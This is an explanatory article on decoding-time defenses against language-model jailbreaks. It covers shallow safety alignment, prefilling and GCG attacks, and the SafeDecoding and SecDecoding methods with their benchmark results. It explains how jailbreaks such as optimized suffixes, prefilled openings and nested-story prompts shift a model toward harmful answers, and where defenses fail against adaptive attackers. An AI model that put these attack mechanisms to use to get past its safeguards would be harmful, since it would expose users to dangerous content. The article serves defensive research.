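# Decoding-time defenses against jailbreaks and harmful generation

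## How a language model picks its words and where jailbreaks act

Decoding-time defenses are safeguards that act while a language model generates a response. Some change the probabilities of the next words. Others compare several outputs, let the model discard an unsafe start, or stop the response partway. Researchers developed many of them from 2023 onward to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Safety training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) before release, but many jailbreaks still worked on models trained this way. A decoding-time defense can often add protection without retraining the main model. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim this advantage for decoding-time work in general.

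### From scores to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model takes in the user's prompt and its own answer so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, the next-token distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential is positive for every score, so even a very unlikely token keeps a small probability. Decoding repeatedly picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

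Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary is about to answer a harmful request. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, while "Sure" and "Here" begin compliant answers. The logits are invented.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 64.4% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Sorry | 2 | 23.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Sure | 1 | 8.7% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Here | 0 | 3.2% | 0 | 0 |

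Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model would refuse every time. Random sampling draws from the whole distribution, so about one answer in eight would start by complying. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, only the two refusal tokens remain. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The two refusal tokens reach only 88.1%, so a higher p also includes "Sure". Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and a temperature of 2 would raise the compliant share from 11.9% to 26.9%.

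These differences matter because an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt has an 11.9% chance of producing a compliant opening, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one.

### What a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak shifts the distribution toward the answer the attacker wants. The common attacks differ in how they do it:

- Optimized suffixes are strings that an algorithm such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) finds with the help of the model's gradients and appends to the request.
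- Model-rewritten prompts come out of an automated search, in which PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt and AutoDAN mutates and recombines earlier prompts.
- Role-play templates are ready-made texts that wrap the request in a fictional scene or persona.
- Prefilling leaves the prompt alone and fixes the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from them.

GCG and prefilling both target the opening of the response, though by different mechanisms. A GCG search usually maximizes the probability of an affirmative opening, which is much easier than optimizing for the harmful content itself, and leaves the rest to the model. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, under a GCG attack. They found that "Sure" dominated the first position, although tokens that begin a refusal still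 ranked near the top.

### Why the first tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) give the standard explanation of why the opening of an answer matters so much in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training "shallow" when it changes a model's next-token distributions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. Their evidence comes from small models of the time, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions.

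Their main measurement compares each safety-trained model with the base model from which its developers made it. Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each instruction, fed it to both models token by token, and at each position $k$ computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. For both model families it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the untrained one did.

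A second experiment tested the effect of the opening alone on base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers fixed a short refusal phrase as the start of its answer, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal tends to continue as one. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, raising the probability of "I cannot" without changing how the model continues from there.

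Ordinary training does little to teach the model more than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores text that the model generated itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning that could lower its reward.

Qi and colleagues exposed the gap directly by prefilling, which meant fixing the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. They then trained the same model further on 256 "safety recovery" examples, many of which start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. After this training, they repeated the attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful output, as judged by GPT-4. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two other collections of harmful requests.

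| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

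The first five prefilled tokens account for most of the rise in attack success, and the next 35 add only 15 percentage points. Recovery training stops nearly all prefilling attacks and lowers general benchmark scores only slightly, but GCG still succeeds almost one time in five. This suggests that shallow alignment explains much, but not all, of what suffix attacks exploit. Qi and colleagues do not claim that it explains every vulnerability.

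The same pattern appeared when the researchers deliberately removed the safety training. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's next-token distributions changed most at the first tokens of the answer. A longer run of this training raised the rate to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when a penalty kept the distributions, mainly those for the first five tokens, close to the originals.

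### Whether later work confirms it

Prefilling the start of a response sharply reduces refusals in most models that researchers have been able to test. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% on open models that included OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, held up better at short lengths but fell below 25% at 100 tokens. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed helps, but its protection weakens as the prefill gets longer. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 with this training, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, after 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest stretch in the original recipe. The unmodified model almost never refused at that length.

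*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the broadest test. Prefilling produced harmful answers from all 50 models tested, and larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones. An attacker who could try every prefill in the study succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost every recent large model. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the attacker still succeeded on 75% of requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise ranks three reasoning models as the safest of the 32 tested, and reports that attacking through a fixed response prefix multiplied success rates by 3.4 on average.

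Token-level measurements agree more on the direction of the change across token positions than on how steep it is. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens to which the base model still assigns a higher probability than its safety-trained version does. Harmful contexts had 50% more of these tokens than benign ones at the first three positions and 40% more from the fifteenth position on, so the change looks more gradual than abrupt.

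Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training mostly affects the opening of a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with fairly high confidence, so the later tokens provide only a weak training signal. They also found that the model is vulnerable after the opening. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, the model could go on to write the harmful answer, even after a long stretch of refusing. A model tends to continue from the most recent text, wherever it appears in the response, so a defense that checks only the first few tokens would miss this.

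Shallowness also depends on how a language model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of a common form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the common form between positions 20 and 100 of harmful answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, trains a model to assess the conversation before it replies, and the divergence from the version without that training then spreads over the whole assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the response after safety training that uses the model's reasoning. However, divergence only measures how much two models differ, and only testing them with attacks can establish whether the difference makes one of them safer. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the original paper, said in Princeton University's *Why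 it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

### Where a defense can act

The earliest point where a defense can act is the prompt. A defense can send several altered copies of the prompt to the model and compare the answers, as SmoothLLM does. It only needs to send prompts and read responses, so it works without access to the model's internals.

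A defense that changes the token probabilities must read the logits at every step and control which token comes next. Many designs also run a second model alongside the first, such as a safety expert, which is a model tuned to refuse harmful requests. Making the expert from the original model requires the original's weights.

Defenses that act on the text already written need different levels of access. Training a model to discard its own unsafe start requires the weights, and so does reading warning signs from its internal states, since the operator has to run the model to see them. A separate classifier that checks the response as it grows needs only the text. Text access is also enough for the last point, the screen, if the operator controls the application and can stop the display or withdraw what the user has begun to see.

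Outside users of a commercial model rarely control decoding, and they have lost some of the control they had. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude's interface supported prefilling when Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) circulated the first version of their paper, but the Claude 4.6 models reject prefill requests. Logit-based defenses are therefore mainly a tool for the company that runs the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs one can leave the defense out, so decoding-time defenses offer little protection in that case.

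### Threat models and measures

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which a GCG search requires. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read responses, which is enough for PAIR or a role-play template. A static attack is a fixed prompt made without knowledge of the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed to beat that defense, and may succeed even if the defense stops every static attack.

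The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden content. The judge can be a rule, a model or a person. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Struppek and colleagues used 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each, and in their strictest count, the attack on a request succeeded if any of the 115 prefills worked. For comparison, they sent each request 115 times with no prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Such figures are not comparable with success rates based on a single attempt per request.

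The choice of judge can distort the result just as badly. The simplest judge searches the response for refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. If someone asks how to break into a house, and the model writes "I cannot help with that" but then lists the steps anyway, this judge records a refusal. The responses that Lyu and colleagues produced by inserting text into refusals follow this pattern. The judge also wrongly records a success when a model politely changes the subject without using any of the listed phrases. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by using GPT-4 as the judge, and Struppek and colleagues counted a success only if two separate safety models both found the response harmful. Phrase matching is still in use, however. Zhang and colleagues detected refusals that way, so their figures measure how often a model refused in the expected words rather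 than how often it produced harmful responses.

A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request, so it should be tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) compares a defense that mixes the logits of two models with a crude baseline that starts every answer with a refusal. The baseline did about as well against attacks as the lower-compute setting of the defense, and the two differed clearly only on harmless requests. Measured over-refusal also depends on the test set. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an unmodified Gemma 2 model refused none of the school mathematics problems in one benchmark, but 14% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection built around harmless questions that sound dangerous.

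## SafeDecoding and the safety-tuned copy of the model

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues presented at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, changes how a model chooses the first two tokens of its answer. Safety training changes this part of the answer most, and many jailbreaks target it. For these two tokens, SafeDecoding runs the original model alongside a safety-tuned copy, called the safety expert, and raises the probability of tokens that the expert favors more than the original does. The original model then writes the rest of the answer alone.

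SafeDecoding builds on how Vicuna responds to a GCG attack. "Sure" is the most likely first token, but refusal openings such as "I", "Sorry" and "As" still rank close behind it. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model retains some awareness of the attack. A defense can turn the answer into a refusal by reordering only the top few of Vicuna's roughly 32,000 tokens.

### Training the expert

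To train the expert, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. They generated two responses to each request with the original model and kept only those that GPT-4 classified as explicit refusals, which left at most 72 examples. They avoided requests similar to those in AdvBench because they planned to use it for testing.

They then tuned the model on these examples with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The tuning took less than a minute for each model.

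SafeDecoding trains its expert model on the original model's own refusals because it can only use tokens that both models rank highly. Public training sets contain refusals worded differently, and tuning on them tends to shift the first tokens of every answer. Fewer sensible first tokens would then rank highly in both models, and SafeDecoding might have to choose a token that makes no sense in context.

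This step was harder with Dolphin, one of the test models, which seldom refused anything because its developer had tuned it to be "uncensored". Xu and colleagues got refusals from it by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

### Combining the two distributions

At each of the first $m$ positions, SafeDecoding takes these steps:

1. Both models compute a next-token distribution for the same prompt and the same answer so far.
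2. SafeDecoding compares the $k$ most probable tokens of each model, starting with $k = 1$, and raises $k$ until the two lists share at least $c$ tokens. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates.
3. It gives each candidate $x$ a new value:

$$P(x) = p_{\text{model}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p_{\text{model}}(x)\big)$$

4. It normalizes these values so that they sum to one, and then picks a token by greedy choice, top-p sampling or any other standard method.

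The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the expert's influence. At 0 the formula returns the original model's probabilities, and at 1 it returns the expert's. Higher values exaggerate the expert's differences from the original. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the formula as model arithmetic, since it adds and subtracts the predictions of different models. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$, which makes the new value three times the expert's probability minus twice the original's. They set $m = 2$ and $c = 5$, and used greedy decoding for the rest of the answer.

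In this example, the probabilities are invented and $c = 3$. Under attack, the original model ranks "Sure" (0.80), "Here" (0.07), "I" (0.06) and "As" (0.03) highest. The expert's top four are "I" (0.70), "As" (0.15), "Sorry" (0.06) and "Sure" (0.05). The top-three lists share only "I", but the top-four lists share "Sure", "I" and "As", so these become the candidates. For a harmless request, suppose both models rank "Sure", "Here" and "I" highest.

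| Request | Token | Original model | Expert | New value, α = 3 | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 |
| Attack | I | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 0.84 |
| Attack | As | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | Sure | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Harmless | Here | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Harmless | I | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Under the attack, the value for "Sure" falls to −1.45, which cannot be a probability. Xu and colleagues say they normalize the values but do not explain how they treat negative ones. Dividing by the sum would leave "Sure" negative and put "I" at 2.15, so the table sets negative values to zero before normalizing. This choice does not affect the example under greedy decoding, because "I" has the highest value either way.

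With the harmless request, "Sure" remains the most likely token, so greedy decoding still complies. But the probability of "I" rises from 0.10 to 0.28, even though the expert gives it only 0.15. "I" can also begin a helpful answer, but an expert trained only on refusals probably favors it because so many refusals begin with it. An operator who samples at random would therefore see more refusals of harmless requests.

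Greedy decoding can over-refuse too. Let $d$ be the lead of "Sure" over "I" in the original model, and $d_{\text{expert}}$ its lead in the expert. After the combination, the lead is

$$\alpha\, d_{\text{expert}} - (\alpha - 1)\, d$$

With $\alpha = 3$, "I" wins when the expert's lead is below two thirds of the original's. In the harmless example the original's lead is 0.50, so a lead below 0.33 in the expert is enough. SafeDecoding can therefore refuse a request that each model would have answered on its own. The same exaggeration helps against jailbreaks, because SafeDecoding can still refuse when a jailbreak partly works on the expert, provided that it works clearly less well on the expert than on the original.

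The candidate list limits this effect. On most harmless requests the original model ranks refusal openings low, so the two lists can share five other tokens before a refusal opening appears in both. SafeDecoding then cannot choose the refusal, however high a probability the expert gives it. The defense also depends on "Sorry" keeping its high rank under attack. If an attack pushed every refusal opening far down the original model's ranking, none would make the candidate list, and the expert could not restore them.

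### Results on five early chat models

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models from 2023, each with about seven billion weights. They attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and with three sets of ready-made prompts. DeepInception hides the request in a story within a story, SAP30 contains semi-automatically written attacks, and the template set combines 77 jailbreaks from a public website with AdvBench requests. They also sent undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

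The table gives the attack success rate without and with SafeDecoding.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 98% → 18% | 90% → 8% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 72% → 6% | 72% → 12% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
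| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 16% | 88% → 7% | 89% → 65% |
| Templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 59% → 4% | 62% → 8% | 89% → 44% |
| AdvBench, undisguised | 8% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 28% → 2% | 80% → 18% | 90% → 66% |
| HEx-PHI, undisguised | 17% → 1% | 2% → 1% | 37% → 1% | 55% → 16% | 89% → 51% |

SafeDecoding improved Vicuna the most. None of the six other defenses brought DeepInception's success rate below 88% on this model. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text stopped every GCG prompt, whose suffixes look like gibberish, but let the readable attacks through. Llama 2 had much less room for improvement because its own training already stopped most of the attacks. A simpler defense that puts a sample refusal in the prompt stopped all six attacks on Llama 2, while SafeDecoding let through 4% of the PAIR prompts. However, the sample refusal cut Llama 2's score on a general quality benchmark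 from 6.38 to 3.96.

Dolphin is the clear exception. SafeDecoding substantially reduced GCG's success against it, but the defended model still complied with most undisguised requests, and DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defense. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe the reduction for Dolphin as substantial too. The weaker protection fits how SafeDecoding works. It amplifies refusals that the original model already ranks fairly high, and a model stripped of its safety training may have few to amplify.

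The tests with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR used 50 requests per model, so a single answer changes the attack success rate by two percentage points. Even if none of the 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be almost 6%. The differences between 0% and 4% in the table are therefore too small to rank the defenses, but the drops of 80 points or more on Vicuna are far too large to be due to chance.

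### Why not use the expert alone?

Xu and colleagues found that replacing Vicuna with the expert alone was less effective than SafeDecoding against each of three attacks. The expert let through 8% of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts and 18% of the PAIR prompts. The arithmetic above may explain the difference, since the combined system can refuse even when the expert is more likely to comply than refuse.

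The expert was also a poor assistant. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10 on tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, it scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna. Its training had made it refuse many harmless requests. SafeDecoding restored most of the lost quality by letting the original model write everything after the second token and by limiting the expert to tokens that both models rank highly.

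Xu and colleagues also asked the expert to classify each prompt as harmful or not, so that the system could block harmful prompts before answering. This worked much less well. On Vicuna, AutoDAN still succeeded 70% of the time and DeepInception 98%. On Llama 2, the classifier left the success rates almost unchanged, because the model often answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The expert refused DeepInception prompts every time when it answered them directly, but it almost never classified them as harmful. Training on a few dozen refusals seems to have changed how the model begins its answers without making it much better at judging prompts. The comparison reveals little about guard models, because this expert had no training in classification.

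One expert may be enough for several models. Xu and colleagues tuned a "universal" expert from Vicuna on refusals from several models and paired it with Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The results were close to those of the individual experts. For example, GCG succeeded on Guanaco 20% of the time with the universal expert and 18% with Guanaco's own, and PAIR succeeded on Vicuna 0% of the time with the universal expert and 4% with Vicuna's own. All three models belong to the Llama family and divide text into the same tokens, which lets the formula compare probabilities token by token. The test does not show that an expert can protect a model with a different vocabulary.

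### How sensitive the defense is to its settings

The ablations, which varied one setting at a time, covered only Vicuna. Raising $\alpha$, $m$ or $c$ lowered both the attack success rate and the harmfulness of the answers, but Xu and colleagues report that increases beyond $\alpha = 3$, $m = 2$ and $c = 7$ changed little. Their main experiments used $c = 5$, slightly below that level.

The plateau in $\alpha$ follows from the formula. At $\alpha = 1$, a refusal beats "Sure" only if the expert gives the refusal a higher probability. At $\alpha = 3$, it wins when the lead of "Sure" over the refusal is less than 67% as large in the expert as in the original model, and at $\alpha = 5$ when it is less than 80% as large. This threshold can never exceed 100%, so each further increase in $\alpha$ gains less. A larger $c$ lengthens the candidate list, so it can include lower-ranked refusal openings.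 This should worsen responses to harmless requests, where these openings also become available, but the ablations measured only attacks.

Random sampling weakens the protection a little. When Xu and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling, the attack success rate rose with $p$, because the model could still sample harmful openings despite their reduced probability. They regard this as a trade-off for more varied answers.

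Applying the formula to every token, rather than only the first few, would double much of the computation, and Xu and colleagues expected it to make answers too cautious. They justified the short span by pointing to GCG, an attack that succeeds by getting the model to begin with an affirmative phrase. SafeDecoding assumes the reverse, that a model that begins with a refusal will usually keep refusing. Qi and colleagues' experiments with base models support this assumption for most requests, but the models still gave some harmful answers after a fixed refusal.

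### Effects on harmless requests and speed

In the original tests, SafeDecoding barely affected ordinary answers. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 (1%) and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07 (5%). On Just-Eval, where answers to 800 instructions are graded from 1 to 5, Vicuna lost about 4% in helpfulness and 5% in depth but gained slightly in clarity. Both benchmarks mix many kinds of task, and neither focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

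Other researchers have measured losses of different sizes. *SafeInt* (2025), which presents a competing defense, reports a 7% drop in Vicuna's MT-Bench score, from 5.21 to 4.84. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports an average decline of 1% on two models.

The most unfavorable figures for SafeDecoding come from *MoGU* (2024), another competing defense. With SafeDecoding, 53.6% of Llama 2's answers to harmless instructions contained a refusal phrase, compared with 16.5% under MoGU, which was close to the undefended model's rate. On two other models, the rates with SafeDecoding were 39.5% and 97.1%. Phrase matching overstates refusals, since "I cannot" also occurs in helpful answers, but GPT-based ratings of answer quality were also lower with SafeDecoding. A rate of 97% is hard to reconcile with the small losses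 Xu and colleagues measured. Differences in the models, the test questions or the training of the expert could all contribute, and an operator would have to measure over-refusal again for each new expert.

SafeDecoding uses the expert on every request, even when nothing suggests an attack. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) proposes a variant that also trains an expert, using little compute, but adds a single neuron as a gate to balance the expert's guidance against the model's own abilities.

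Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. The two models run together only for the first two tokens, so the relative slowdown is smaller for long answers and larger for very short ones. The expert also has to process the entire prompt before the first word can appear, so a long prompt could cause a noticeable delay even if the average time per token stays low. A smaller expert can reduce this work.

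### Refusal phrases as a measure of success

The attack success rates above come from a judge that matches refusal phrases such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an". This is an awkward choice for SafeDecoding in particular, because the defense works by pushing the first two tokens toward such openings.

Because phrase matching has limits, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average rating fell from 4.70 to 1.12 under GCG, from 4.92 to 1.08 under AutoDAN and from 3.62 to 1.08 under DeepInception.

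On Guanaco, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. That average could mean that most answers were mildly harmful, or that 38% were as harmful as possible and the rest completely safe. Either way, far more than 2% of the answers must have contained something harmful. On Dolphin, where the same attack succeeded every time, the average rating rose from 3.04 to 3.60.

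In one example from the paper, Guanaco apologizes that it cannot write the requested story, offers a general overview instead, and then starts on the first layer of the story. Xu and colleagues call cases where the model first refuses and then complies rare, but they found 31 in 250 answers, or about one in eight. The expert has no influence after the second token, while the attack prompt remains in the original model's context. A larger $m$ might help. The ablations that found no benefit beyond $m = 2$ covered only Vicuna, not Guanaco.

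SafeDecoding did much worse in an independent test with a different judge. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, compared 16 defenses on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, using 50 harmful instructions from HarmBench and the safety model Llama Guard 3 as the judge. AutoDAN attacks succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 66% with SafeDecoding, while Xu and colleagues had measured 0% with SafeDecoding. In the AISafetyLab test, a defense that has the model evaluate its own answers stopped every AutoDAN attack.

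The harmful requests and attack prompts differed as well as the judge, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues had built the defense into their own software, so the gap between 66% and 0% cannot be attributed to the judge alone. They also caution that their evaluation sometimes produces inconsistent results and unfair comparisons. Still, the 66% is strong evidence against treating the 0% as a general property of SafeDecoding, even on Vicuna.

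### Attack prompts made for the undefended model

Xu and colleagues generated GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts separately for each model, except that some of the prompts for Falcon and Dolphin came from attacks on Llama 2. They report no attack optimized against SafeDecoding itself. They also released prompts from these methods and DeepInception as a fixed collection, *SafeDecoding Attackers*, which indicates that the attacks were static. GCG searched for a suffix that made "Sure" likely in the original model, but the defended system chose its first tokens from a different distribution, which the search did not account for.

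An adaptive test would run the search again on the complete system. *SafeInt* reports such a test of its own defense, in which GCG and AutoDAN optimize their prompts against the defended model. Without such a test, the results for SafeDecoding measure protection only against attackers who do not adjust to it.

None of the six attacks used prefilling, either. After a prefill, SafeDecoding can act only on the tokens that follow, when a harmful answer may already be under way. The expert might still refuse at that point, but its training examples all begin with a refusal. Unlike the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, they don't show a harmful answer being stopped partway.

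Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work could prompt new attacks designed to evade SafeDecoding. To counter these, they propose investigating whether to choose $\alpha$ and $m$ at random, so that an attacker would not know the exact distribution in advance. They report no experiments with this idea.

The ablations give reason to doubt that randomizing the settings would help much. If the system draws only from the range where the defense works well, its behavior changes little between draws, and a prompt that beats one setting will probably beat the others. If it also draws weaker settings, an attacker can repeat a prompt until it meets one of them. A prompt that works with one tenth of the settings has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, whereas a fixed setting with greedy decoding would give the same answer every time.

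Randomizing $\alpha$ also doesn't help against an attack that works equally well on both models. If "Sure" leads "I" by $d$ in both the expert and the original, its combined lead is $\alpha d - (\alpha - 1)d = d$ for any $\alpha$, so "Sure" still beats "I". Such prompts may not be hard to find, because the expert is the same model with a minute of extra training. The expert alone complied with 18% of the PAIR prompts, even though they weren't optimized against it.

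## Small safety models that guide a large one

SafeDecoding tunes its expert from the model it protects, so the expert is as large as that model. Tuning is quick for a model with seven billion weights, but tuning one with 70 billion takes far more hardware. Every token that the expert helps choose also requires a pass through the expert as well as the large model, and the operator needs a new expert whenever the large model changes.

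Two methods from 2025 use small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, to guide a large model toward safer responses. SecDecoding measures how safety tuning changes a small model's predictions and applies the same change to the large model. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) mixes the predictions of a small safe model with those of the large one. Both can also use the small model to speed up generation through speculative decoding.

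### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally needs one pass to generate each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens, for example five. The large model then processes all five in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position. This takes much less time than generating five tokens one after another.

The system then decides how many of the drafted tokens to keep. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the system accepts it with probability

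$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

Suppose the draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.3. The system accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Since the draft model proposes "Sure" half the time, the word appears with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as with the large model alone.

After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference $p - q$. This correction makes the output follow the large model's distribution exactly, so a poor draft model only slows generation.

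### SecDecoding

SecDecoding needs a small base model and a safety-tuned version of it. In *SecDecoding* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the safety-tuned version on the 36 harmful requests from the SafeDecoding experiments, paired with refusals from a larger model of the same family. They added 18 harmless questions with the small model's own answers, so that the two models would differ as little as possible on ordinary requests.

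The method relies on the finding that safety-tuned models gave refusal tokens a higher probability than before tuning, even when they still answered a harmful request. The difference between the twins can therefore help guide the large model even if the safer twin would not refuse on its own.

At each position $t$, SecDecoding subtracts the base model's logits from the twin's and adds the scaled difference to the logits of the large model:

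$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t^{\text{large}} + \alpha_t\,\big(z_t^{\text{twin}} - z_t^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The strength $\alpha_t$ depends on how much the twins disagree and how long the answer already is:

$$\alpha_t = 10\,\big(1 - e^{-10\,d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

Here $d_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the twins' probabilities for a fixed list of "safety tokens". These are mostly refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", with some words of consent such as "sure". A token counts only if at least one twin gives it a probability above a set threshold.

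For example, suppose "Sure" leads "I" by 2 logits in the large model. On a harmful request, "Sure" also leads by 2 in the small base model but trails by 2 in the twin. If these are the only two tokens, $d_1$ is about 1.5 and $\alpha_1$ is almost 10, so "Sure" goes from leading by 2 in the large model to trailing by about 38. On a harmless request, suppose "Sure" leads by 2 in the base model and 1.8 in the twin. Then $\alpha_1$ is only 3.6, and the lead in the large model falls from 2 to 1.3.

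Unlike SafeDecoding, SecDecoding can also raise a refusal that the large model ranks very low.

SecDecoding switches off for the rest of the answer once $\alpha_t$ falls below one millionth. This would take about 320 tokens if the two small models kept disagreeing strongly. But if neither model gives any listed token a probability above the threshold, $d_t$ is zero and the defense stops immediately. According to the formula, an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later could therefore continue without the defense.

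Wang and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of attack, including GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and requests in other languages. The table gives the average attack success rates. All the large models except Qwen2-7B were "uncensored" versions, whose safety training other developers had removed.

| Large model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
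| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The results on uncensored models are the most interesting because SafeDecoding gave the uncensored Dolphin little protection in its original tests. Outside guidance seems to help when the large model has few refusals of its own to amplify. The gap between the two defenses on the largest models is less certain, because Wang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to tune SafeDecoding's settings extensively.

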